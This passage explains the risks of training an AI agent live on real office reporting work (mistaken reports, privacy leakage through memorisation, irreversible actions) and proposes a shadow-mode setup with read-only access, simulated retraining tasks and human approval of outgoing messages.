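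Failures during live training would also have real consequences. At a 50% pass rate, half of the reports would contain a mistake, and a manager might act on it before anyone noticed. An agent that explores is even riskier, because it sometimes has to try actions whose effects it can't predict. Limiting it to safe actions protects the company but removes some of the experience that made live training attractive.

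Privacy is harder to protect in real work than in a simulation. A real inbox contains messages from customers and employees who never agreed to help train a model, and the model may later repeat something it has memorised. Deleting the original email doesn't remove its influence from the model's weights. Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity either, since a salary and a job title together may identify someone.

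Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential figure to a customer. Restoring an earlier version of the model after a bad update doesn't reverse decisions that people made using its reports. Live systems also break, so the developer has to exclude from training any attempts that failed because of an expired password or an unavailable server, as with crashes in the simulated office.

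A safer approach is to have the agent prepare each report while an employee still does the job and sends the final version. The agent can read the records but can't change them or contact anyone. With permission from the people involved, the developer compares the agent's report with the employee's and rebuilds the agent's failures as simulated tasks, using invented names and figures. If the agent missed an unwritten rule about returns, the new task can test that rule in eight identical simulated offices without risking a real report. This method can't show how colleagues would have answered the agent's questions. To learn that, the developer can next let the agent send questions to a few employees who have agreed to this, while a person still approves every message that leaves the company.
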